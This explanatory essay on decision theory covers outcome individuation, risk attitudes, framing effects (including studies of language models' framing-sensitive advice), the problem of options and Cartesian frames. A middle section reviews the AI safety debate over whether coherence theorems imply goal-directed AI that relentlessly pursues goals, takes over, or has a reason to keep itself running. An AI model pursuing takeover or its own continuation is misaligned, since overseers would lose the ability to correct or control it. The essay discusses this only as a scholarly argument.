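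James Dreier's rule is more permissive. In *Rational preference* (1996), he allows a distinction if the agent has a preference that depends on it. To test Maurice, we ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and "home, when the alternative was Rome". If he prefers the latter, he does distinguish the two ways of staying home. If he hadn't noticed that his choices formed a cycle, or doesn't care what the alternative was, his preferences are irrational. Thoma points out that Joyce's rule for specifying outcomes is equivalent to Dreier's, while Broome's and Pettit's rules may lead to coarser descriptions, and the axioms restrict a person's choices more when descriptions are coarser.

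The choice Dreier asks Maurice to imagine could never happen, because a stay at home whose only alternative is Rome can't also have mountaineering as an alternative. Dreier accepts that no behaviour could reveal a preference in such a choice. He also accepts that observers can't tell from choices alone that someone's preferences are intransitive, and have to ask the person what they prefer.

Mamou objects with a character called Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home. She doesn't distinguish two ways of staying home, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, yet her choices seem just as reasonable. Dreier could answer that the test should apply to Rome, the outcome she does split. Mamou foresees this and replies that agents would then have to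 consider a great many impossible comparisons. With ten options there are 90 labelled outcomes. Checking all of them before choosing would be a heavy burden, but a critic who suspects a particular inconsistency needs to ask about only a few.

Mamou divides the work between two theories. Decision theory determines what is consistent under a given description of the problem, assuming that the description includes everything the agent cares about. A separate theory of representation would determine which description is right. On this view, Maurice can claim that three outcomes are enough or that he needs four, but not both, and a moderate Humean who evaluates preferences within a description hasn't contradicted herself. This is a fair account of how decision theorists work in practice. But it leaves Broome's question to the theory of representation, and Mamou acknowledges that a Humean might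 still lose the argument there.

### Regret or caution?

Dreier's question is also useful for the Allais choices. We can ask someone who chose A and D whether having nothing would be worse after turning down a sure million. Some people will say yes, but others may say that it would be no worse and that they chose A because they wanted a guarantee.

Buchak's objection to redescription concerns this second group. She holds that people can care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes, for example about how bad the worst one is, without thinking that any outcome is worse for being part of the gamble. Redescribing the outcomes would then misrepresent an attitude to risk as a difference in how much the person values the outcomes. Her risk-weighted theory represents the attitude directly. Her cautious agent, who squares the chances of doing better, makes both Allais choices with the original utilities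 of 0, 1 and 1.5. B, for instance, is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.9851.

A determined defender of expected utility can copy these values by changing the utility of "nothing" from one gamble to the next.

| Gamble | Risk-weighted value | Utility of "nothing" that gives the same expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (does not occur) |
| B | 0.9851 | −5.49 |
| C | 0.0121 | −0.11 |
| D | 0.0150 | −0.15 |

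We worked out the last column from the choices, so it fits them perfectly. Because we could pick a separate utility for each gamble, we could have fitted the opposite choices just as easily. Buchak's rule uses the same function for every gamble, so observers can test it on new gambles.

Schwarz would still keep the ordinary expected-utility rule and put the restrictions on the utility function, and he notes that Richard Pettigrew rewrote Buchak's theory this way in 2015. If the restrictions are equivalent, the two versions predict the same choices, and the dispute is over which explains them better. Buchak's version seems better for a person who sincerely expects no regret. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call modelling regret by refining outcomes "utterly unpractical", and Schwarz concedes that they may be right for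 some applications.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Someone trying to predict a future AI system can't use Dreier's test, because they can't yet ask the system anything. For years, many people in AI safety nevertheless hoped to learn something about such systems from the axioms alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued that strong optimisation would remove any inconsistency that humans could easily spot, since inconsistent agents waste resources, as Maurice did with his $3. He concluded that very capable agents should look to us like expected-utility maximisers. Many readers further concluded that such agents would relentlessly pursue goals, and would be dangerous if the goals were even slightly wrong.

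In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to that last step, using a construction that others had noticed before him. Take any policy whatever. Let h be a history, meaning the full sequence of what the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be the agent's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up these numbers over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so it maximises U. This is the labelling trick from Maurice's case applied to a whole life. No history ever occurs twice, so no two choices can conflict.

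Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can twitch or stay still at each of three steps, which gives eight possible sequences of actions. Let U be the number of twitches in a sequence, so that twitching three times scores 3 and staying still throughout scores 0. The robot maximises U, although we wouldn't say it was trying to achieve anything. No series of trades could exploit it either, because it would respond to every offer by twitching.

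The construction needs a small repair if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose its battery runs out after three steps, but spending one step at a charger adds ten more. A robot that recharged first could then twitch twelve times and score 12, so always twitching would no longer be optimal. A commenter on Shah's essay proposed giving the agent 0 forever after its first departure from the policy. Recharging first then scores nothing, and twitching until the battery dies is optimal again. The choice of outcomes therefore affects whether the robot has a reason to keep itself running. It would have one if it valued the total number of twitches, but it need not if its utility depends on exactly which actions it took.

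Shah thought people might well build goal-directed AI systems, so he did not conclude that AI would be harmless. But he thought any argument that people would build such systems had to rely on facts about the builders rather than on a theorem. He also pointed out that most of the axioms concern gambles. If an AI could predict everything with certainty, transitivity would be almost the only axiom that still applied, and it would be very surprising if transitivity alone implied that an AI would take over the world.

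Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined in 2019 whether describing outcomes more coarsely could save the argument. His traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences are cyclic if the outcomes are places, but they need not be if the outcomes are whole journeys, because the traveller may enjoy round trips. Requiring preferences to concern only the state of the world at each moment would exclude ordinary goals, such as wanting a book to be read by at least one person every year for a thousand years, or wanting to play a song from beginning to end. No single moment determines whether such goals have been achieved.

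The argument has no force even when restricted to momentary states, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. The trip is a cycle only if we ignore those differences, and nothing in the axioms justifies ignoring them. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk openly about goal-directedness, even though it is vaguer.

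### Replies, and what remains of the argument

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but replies that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is a *good idea* to model the agent as a maximiser. This seems right about the robot. To write down its U, we must already know what it will do after every history, so U predicts nothing that the policy doesn't. A utility function that counted games of chess won would be much shorter than a list of moves, and would predict moves that weren't on the list. But this argument doesn't show that capable AI systems will have short utility functions.

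AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a weaker conclusion, that anything with even weak goals has a reason to become more consistent in pursuing them. AI Impacts also presents the opposing case. An airline might claim to have money-pumped a passenger who paid for several flights and ended up back at home, but the passenger isn't worried. A twitching creature might likewise care about "whole delicate histories" rather than just where it ends up. Ngo replied to the weaker conclusion that we still have to work out from behaviour which goals an agent weakly has, and that the answer again depends on how we choose to describe the outcomes.

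Thornley (2023) makes a different criticism, about the mathematics, in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley says that writers on AI safety often cited theorems as showing that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, but that no such theorems exist.

The philosopher Adam Bales has since broken the argument into three claims, and he rejects all of them. The first is that an agent who violates any of the standard axioms can be exploited. Bales finds no argument that this holds for the continuity axiom, which rules out treating one outcome as infinitely worse than another. An agent who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of something terrible, and still pay it if the chance were a thousand times smaller. This may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent loses money.

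The second claim is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales expects some pressure in this direction, but thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity would outweigh the benefits. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like Maurice's, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Real swindlers also tend to rely on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these.

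The third claim is that learning that an AI maximises expected utility would be informative. Bales agrees with Shah that it wouldn't be, unless we also restrict the utility functions the AI might have. An agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back could still be maximising expected utility if it values having each item at a particular time. We might restrict the utility functions by studying how current systems are trained or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. Bales then wonders whether those restrictions would be more informative than the expected-utility model itself.

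More recent exchanges focus on training. Yudkowsky objects that Shah's construction misses the point because reinforcement learning usually grades an agent by later results. An agent that ran in circles would score poorly, he argues, and training would eliminate a preference for circular histories long before the agent became powerful. An earlier reply to Ngo similarly suggested merging any two histories that no optimisation process would ever treat differently. If nobody selects AI systems for one exact sequence of random twitches over another, all such sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank one above another.

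This argument is much stronger, and it limits how finely outcomes can be distinguished, which the axioms do not. Broome based his limit on good reasons and Dreier based his on what the agent would say, while this one is based on what the training process rewards. But it depends on how developers train their systems, as Shah had said any such argument would. He came to think it more likely that powerful systems would be goal-directed, because he had become more optimistic about what deep reinforcement learning could achieve. Training also tests an agent in only some situations, and two histories that earned the same reward in training might still differ in a way that matters to the agent elsewhere.

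One participant in the debate imagined a classroom stock market, run with play money, in which bored teenagers care only about making the share prices show funny numbers. They would pass up many easy profits, but they wouldn't be failing by their own standards. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that students who did care about it would then set the prices. Both can be right, because the first claim is about what the bored students want and the second is about which students will still be trading at the end of the lesson.

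## Can it be rational to choose differently when the same options are redescribed?

Maurice defended his choices by claiming that staying home was a different outcome when the alternative was Rome. That defence is harder to use when only the wording of the options changes. Most decision theorists hold that a rational person will make the same choice under any two descriptions of the same acts, states and outcomes. They call this requirement invariance or extensionality.

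### The disease problem

The best-known violation comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' results as numbers of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them as numbers of deaths.

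| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two rows describe the same programmes. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual student choosing inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

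Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. Under the first wording, the sure programme is worth √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. Under the second, the sure programme is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth 2/3 × −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble is now better. (The full theory also gives losses extra weight and distorts probabilities, but neither is needed for the reversal.) A utility function that depended only on how many people were alive at the end could not produce both choices.

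Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean a person's whole conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies, and they varied the acts too. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair is better whether one wins or loses, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The first group had treated the two choices as separate decisions, each with its own acts and outcomes. When 86 other people saw the combined amounts already worked out, all of them chose the better pair.

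Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, who found that the effect of gain and loss wording was reliable, though its size depended on the design of the task. They also raise a doubt about the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while "400 people will die" states it. For a student who took the first to mean that *at least* 200 would be saved, the two sentences described different programmes.

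Tversky and Kahneman regarded framing effects as errors. They compared them to changes in which of two mountains looks taller as a climber moves, when the judgement of relative height should stay the same. In 1986 they called invariance, the requirement that preferences not depend on how options are described, "normatively indispensable". They concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should.

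### Valuing one outcome in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts this verdict on the classic experiments, where people usually miss that the options are equivalent and revise their choices when someone points it out. But in his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and his paper *Rational framing effects* (2022), he argues that a person can know that two descriptions refer to the same outcome and still reasonably value it differently under each.

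His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez gives him these preferences:

following Artemis's will > failing his ships and people > murdering his daughter

Agamemnon knows that the first and last items are the same act. If preferences were about the act itself, he would be contradicting himself. Bermúdez replies that people always choose between outcomes under some description, and he calls preferences like Agamemnon's "quasi-cyclical". Each description makes some reasons vivid and hides others. Someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all the reasons, and so should consider more than one description. Bermúdez thinks that if the resulting preferences conflict, they are still rational because the process that led to them was rational.

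That last step is hard to accept. The need to consider every reason explains why Agamemnon should think about the killing both as obedience and as murder, but not why he should end up with two rankings. He must either give the order or not, and either choice fits both descriptions. Some critics therefore interpret such a person as having incomplete preferences, because he has conflicting values and hasn't yet settled how to weigh them. He needs a principle for weighing them, which standard decision theory doesn't supply because it assumes that preferences are already complete.

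Other critics question whether people choose their frames rationally, since their surroundings often determine which frame they use. A prophet who could switch Agamemnon between the two descriptions could charge him to call off the murder, then charge him again to carry out Artemis's will.

Bermúdez also applies his idea to self-control. Someone may prefer another drink to a clear head tomorrow, yet prefer "having successfully resisted the drink" to drinking it. A 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker provides evidence that redescription helps. Children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy". But a defender of extensionality can explain the drinker's case without giving one outcome two values. Bermúdez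 suggests that resisting may be valuable as a virtue, or as a sign that the person will resist next time, and "a clear head tomorrow" leaves out both features of the sober evening. The new description reminds the drinker of them, much as Loui's renter remembered the head of department, and the drinker then gives the outcome a single value.

Some psychologists defend framing effects on the simpler ground that a speaker's choice of words can convey information. A coach who says that a player "misses 60% of his shots", when he could have said "makes 40%", is hinting at a low opinion of the player. A listener who then thinks less of the player is responding to evidence about what the coach believes. This seems right, but it doesn't count against extensionality, because the two sentences give the listener different information.

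### When longer lists raise probabilities

Redescribing the states can change a person's beliefs as well as their values. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) imagine two health insurance contracts with identical cover. One lists a $500 deductible for "surgery", while the other lists $500 for "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and $500 for "other surgeries". A customer may pay more for the second contract because it brings to mind an operation they had overlooked.

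In Ahn and Ergin's model, the agent attaches a weight ν(E) to each event E. When a description lists the events E₁ to Eₙ, the agent's probability for one of them is its share of the total weight:

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)]

Suppose "surgery" has a weight of 1 and "no surgery" has a weight of 4, so that surgery has a probability of 0.2. Replacing "surgery" with "laminotomy", weighted 0.6, and "other surgeries", weighted 0.9, raises the probability of surgery to 1.5/5.5, or about 0.27. If the two new weights had added up to 1, the wording would have made no difference. When weights always add up like this, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. When every event has the same weight, the agent follows the Laplace rule and treats all the listed events as equally likely. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert did this with two tosses of a coin. He listed "heads on the first toss",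 "tails then heads" and "two tails", which gave him a probability of 2/3 for at least one head instead of the correct 3/4.

In Ahn and Ergin's model, an agent comparing two contracts reads the events listed in both, so the model uses a description that includes every event either contract lists. Under any single description, the agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities stay the same across descriptions. An observer can therefore detect the framing effect only by comparing choices the agent made under different descriptions.

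Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on why the weights fail to add up. A customer who had never heard of laminotomies has learned of another reason they might need surgery, so it may be sensible for them to raise their estimate. In one experiment that Ahn and Ergin cite, business students at Duke estimated the chances of various salaries for recent graduates. Their answers depended heavily on how finely the experimenters divided the salary ranges when the question was about Harvard law graduates, but much less when it was about graduates of their own programme. Ignorance can't explain every case, though. People also gave Sunday a different chance of being the hottest day of the week depending on whether they thought of the other six days separately or together, even though they already knew all seven days.

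### Acts as instructions

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from the language used to describe choices. Its agent ranks instructions such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM, else buy 100 shares of Google". Each instruction combines basic acts with tests, which are sentences that may be true or false. The theorist derives the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences, rather than giving the agent a list of them.

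Their main condition on preferences is a "cancellation" axiom. Take two basic acts, *a* and *b*, and a test *t*. Compare these two pairs of instructions:

- "do *a*" and "do *b*"
- "if *t* then *a* else *b*" and "if *t* then *b* else *a*"

The instructions "do *a*" and "do *b*" form one pair, and "do *a* if *t* is true, otherwise *b*" and "do *b* if *t* is true, otherwise *a*" form another. Whether *t* is true or false, each pair produces *a* once and *b* once. So if the agent likes "do *a*" at least as much as "do *a* if *t* is true, otherwise *b*", it must like "do *b* if *t* is true, otherwise *a*" at least as much as "do *b*". The cancellation axiom extends this reasoning to longer lists of instructions. Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all the instructions, its preferences satisfy the axiom if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility for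 some set of states, set of outcomes, probability and utility function.

The agent also has a "theory", meaning the sentences it takes for granted. With n basic tests there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and in the simplest version each combination that the theory allows is a state. These states can account for framing effects, such as the one found in a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 surgery patients lived through the treatment, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. In this group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of people who read the same figures as deaths. If someone's theory doesn't include the equivalence of "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die", their states include some in which one sentence is true and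 the other false. They can then rank surgery differently under the two descriptions and still maximise expected utility. Blume and colleagues suggest using the probability of those impossible states to measure the framing effect.

This is only a limited defence of choosing differently under redescription. The axiom requires agents to be indifferent between instructions that their *own* theory treats as equivalent. A patient who hasn't done the subtraction can therefore choose differently without violating it, but Agamemnon can't, because he knows that the sacrifice is the murder. The representation is also far from unique. If an agent ranks "do *a*" first, "if *t* then *a* else *b*" second, "if *t* then *b* else *a*" third and "do *b*" last, the ranking is compatible with any probability of *t* above one half. And Blume and colleagues concede that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here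 only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes. An experimenter who tests expected utility needs the same kind of justification, because the test assumes that the subjects are using the experimenter's decision table.

### Do language models change their answers?

People increasingly ask language models for advice, and researchers have begun to test whether the models choose more consistently than people do. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models versions of the disease problem involving an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved all or nothing. They described each problem in terms of both gains and losses. In some runs the model could first read up to four information cards about the options. They collected 11,519 choices, using several paraphrases. The table shows the main comparison,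 with 120 runs for each wording. Figures are rounded.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

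Most of what the cards added counted against the gamble, so a model that had leaned towards gambling under loss wording may have gambled less just because of these new reasons. The smaller gaps in the last column therefore don't show that information made the models less sensitive to framing. Without cards, one model's gap also varied by 50 points between paraphrases that kept the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording.

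These were older models answering without reasoning first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and found that describing outcomes as gains or losses affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of models built for reasoning. Paired comparisons of open models led them to suspect that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of this difference.

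Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models' advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, using 2,880 prompts built from 240 scenarios. One prompt might give an 80% chance of success and its partner a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, at 63.3%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out its reasoning, changed least often, but still at 21.6%. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. In most of the other changes, loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain".

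Rewording a moral dilemma can change a model's answer even when people's answers stay much the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then reworded dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The news site PsyPost reports that people's answers stayed relatively stable, while the models favoured inaction and their answers depended on whether a given choice counted as a "yes" or a "no". For example, a model that leans towards "no" might give that answer both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and they concluded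 that earlier findings about those judgments do not hold.

### Can one utility function describe such a model?

A utility function over outcomes gives an option the same expected utility regardless of wording. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 84% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other. Randomness in its answers can't explain this difference, because a model whose choice probabilities depended only on expected utilities would choose the safe option equally often under both wordings. So no single utility function over lives, dollars and hectares fits its behaviour.

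A utility function could fit these choices again if we counted "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but, as with the twitching robot, it would then predict nothing new. Ahn and Ergin keep one utility function and let the probabilities vary with the description. That might suit a model that judges risks from a list, but not the disease problem, where the prompt states the probabilities.

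Another option is to put every question into a standard form before asking it. In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues restated the probabilities in one form, and the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is useful for anyone who wants steady advice, but whoever picks the standard form also influences the advice. If the form always gives the chance of success, the model will consistently give the answers it gives under gain wording, and that consistency is no evidence that the answers reflect its values.

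Direct reversals were rare in the same study, which suggests a more modest description in which the models leave some options unranked. Blume and colleagues represent such an agent with a set of utility functions that agree only on the comparisons it does make. A model might fit this description if it answers "yes" to one treatment under every wording but varies between "uncertain" and "no" on another. Researchers would have to vary the wording to find out which comparisons a model makes consistently, and do so separately for each model, since the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points on the same four problems.

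## What counts as an act, and where does the agent end?

Two true descriptions of the same act can contain different amounts of information. Suppose someone is about to buy a lottery ticket that will lose. If their decision table lists the act as "buy the losing ticket", it gives them no chance of winning. But they don't know the ticket will lose, so the table misrepresents their choice. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) uses this case to introduce the problem of options. In decision theory, an agent compares its options, so the theory needs a rule for describing them.

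In Schwarz's main example, you find a shrub with blueberries on it, but for all you know they are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of that. Eating a blueberry has utility 1, being poisoned has utility −10, and walking on has utility 0. "Eat a berry from the shrub" has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so you should walk on. "Eat a blueberry" is a true description of the same act, but its expected utility is 1, because it excludes the possibility of poisoning.

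A description can also contain too little information. "Eat something" doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in your bag. "Signal the hand to move" doesn't assume anything about the berry, or even that the hand will move, but it leaves out what makes the choice matter.

Schwarz considers several conditions on how an agent's options should be described. The agent must be able to do what each option describes, and every act the agent could perform needs its own option. The agent must also be able to become certain of taking an option simply by deciding to take it. This last condition excludes "eat the blueberry" even if you have one berry of each kind in front of you, because you can't tell which is which.

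These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Jeffrey imagined a marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and so has thousands of options. "Aim at the target" covers many of them. A description that picked out only one would have to mention exact angles, and the marksman could not be certain of those.

### Decisions or movements?

Hedden (2012) argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that an agent's options are its possible decisions. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She can ford it but seriously doubts that she can. If "ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility leaves out the chance that the water will sweep her away, because anyone who fords a creek gets across. She could decide to ford it and fail, so the expected utility of deciding includes that chance. Hedden also wants people with the same beliefs and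 desires to have the same options. If Jane has a twin who thinks exactly as she does but can't get across, neither can tell which position she is in, so advising one to cross and the other to go home would not help either of them.

One of Hedden's cases separates decisions from outward acts. You would rather stay home than go to church, but you believe God punishes people who decide to stay home and forgives people who forget or oversleep. Suppose staying home is worth 2, going to church 0, and the punishment −10. You also think that if you stay home, there is only a 10% chance that you decided to.

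Stay home: 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 1

Decide to stay home: 2 − 10 = −8

You should stay home if options are outward acts, but you should decide to go to church if options are decisions. The second answer, Hedden's, seems right, because someone who stays home after doing this calculation has not overslept.

In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) replies that even the decisions a person can make depend on the outside world. Suppose you are choosing between investing your savings, spending them on lottery tickets and jumping into a woodchipper. Unknown to you, a guardian angel would alter your brain if you were about to choose the woodchipper. You therefore can't decide to jump, although someone with the same beliefs and desires but no angel could. Buying the lottery tickets would still be a mistake, which counts against Hedden's suggestion that the demands of rationality don't apply to people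 watched by such a being.

Koon adds that anyone could have a mental duplicate who is about to be killed by a bus and has no time to decide. If people had only the options that all their mental duplicates have, nobody would have any options.

Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of tiny movements, one for each muscle or mental faculty under the agent's control. This could still give Hedden's verdict about church, because deciding is something a mental faculty does. Koon's argument defeats the idea that an agent's options depend only on the agent's mind, but it doesn't settle whether options are decisions.

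Schwarz also objects to treating bodily movements as options. Nobody who raises an arm is paralysed, so if "raise my arm" were an option, people who dread paralysis would have an extra reason to raise their arms, which is absurd. But he does not think that decisions, as we ordinarily describe them, solve the problem either. The marksman's decision to shoot at the target doesn't distinguish between the angles at which the shot could be fired.

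Schwarz therefore gives each control state (an internal state that can start an action) its own label. The label describes nothing, and the agent learns from experience what tends to happen when it chooses that label. A robot might learn that choosing label L makes it move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. If it gets evidence that the floor is slippery, it might change both probabilities to 0.5. AI researchers already represent actions similarly. The label contains no information that the robot lacks, and the learned probabilities supply the information about likely results that the description "signal the hand to move" left out.

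### One act or a whole policy?

We also have to decide how much of the future one option can include. In another of Hedden's examples, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to write an article. Suppose that accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 0, and accepting but never writing it is worth −5. If the options are these complete plans, the best one is to accept and write. But the professor thinks there is only a 10% chance of writing the article after accepting. If the options are just to accept or decline, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, so declining is better.

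Hedden recommends declining, because the professor's options are only the decisions available now, and deciding today to write would not get the article written. *What Are Our Options?* also counts sets of actions as options, if the agent can secure them in the right way at the time of choice. On that view, a professor who reliably kept resolutions could choose the whole plan.

Hedden uses his view to reject arguments based on money pumps, such as the trades that cost Maurice $3. If Maurice's options were only the decisions open to him at each moment, he never had the option of refusing the whole series, so the bad result does not prove that he was irrational. Hedden compares a person's earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The comparison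 assumes that the earlier self can't constrain the later one, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Hedden's reply also removes only one argument against cyclic preferences and gives no reason to have them.

In reinforcement learning, an optimal policy is a complete plan that we assume the agent will carry out. A professor modelled this way accepts and then writes. To get the other recommendation, we would have to treat the later procrastination as a risk in the environment. The recommendation therefore depends on whether we count the professor's later self as part of the agent.

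### Drawing the boundary

The same question arises for machines. The table shows three ways to decide where the agent ends in the case of a robot that learned to move around a warehouse.

| The agent is | Actions | Observations | The environment includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control program | Motor commands | Data from the camera and sensors | The motors, the body and the warehouse |
| The whole robot | Movements of the body | Light and contact | The warehouse |
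| The training set-up | Producing a new policy | Rewards and results from many trials | The tasks on which it tests the robot |

Suppose the robot's motor ignores one command in five. If the agent is the program, the motor's unreliability is part of the environment, and a program that always sends the best command is following an optimal policy. If the agent is the whole robot, "move left" is one of its actions, and the same machine is not optimal because it fails to take that action one time in five when it should. Each row of the table gives the agent a different interface with its environment, so the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that this interface fixes the right model does not settle which row to use.

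Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a mathematical way to compare such boundaries. A Cartesian frame has a set of choices for the agent, a set of choices for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for every pair. We can write it as a matrix, like the tables for the omelette or Newcomb's problem. Suppose a piano moves only if two people both push it. If the agent is the first person, the second belongs to the environment:

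| | Second person pushes | Second person rests |
|---|---|---|
| **First person pushes** | piano moves | piano stays |
| **First person rests** | piano stays | piano stays |

If we draw the agent's boundary around both people, the agent has four joint choices. Three of them leave the piano where it is, so Garrabrant and colleagues would merge those three as duplicates. The pair then has two choices, to move the piano or leave it, and the environment has no influence on the result. In contrast, the first person acting alone can guarantee only that the piano stays.

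In this framework, the first person is a subagent of the pair. An agent that gives up some of its options also becomes a subagent of its earlier self. For example, a driver who commits to avoiding a country road loses one row of her matrix. The same mathematics can therefore describe how a member relates to a team and how her later self relates to her earlier one.

### Describing the world more coarsely

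Garrabrant and colleagues also show how a frame changes when its worlds contain less detail. In their example, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and the environment determines which snacks are available.

| | Orange | Apple | Orange and chocolate | Apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **Don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

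Suppose we record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns for orange and apple become identical, and so do the two columns with chocolate. Merging each identical pair leaves a two-by-two matrix.

| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The agent loses nothing by using the smaller matrix, because it doesn't care which fruit it gets. If it enjoyed chocolate and fruit equally, every entry would be 2. The two rows would also merge, and the agent would have no choice to make. Coarser outcomes can therefore reduce the number of acts as well as the number of states. Nobody could reconstruct the larger matrix from the smaller one alone, because many detailed situations fit the same coarse description.

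Garrabrant and colleagues hope the framework will help with Savage's small-worlds problem. But the version in their paper has no probabilities, so it can't yet express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility in either matrix. It also takes the line between agent and environment as given.

### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find agents by experiment instead of assuming where they are. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

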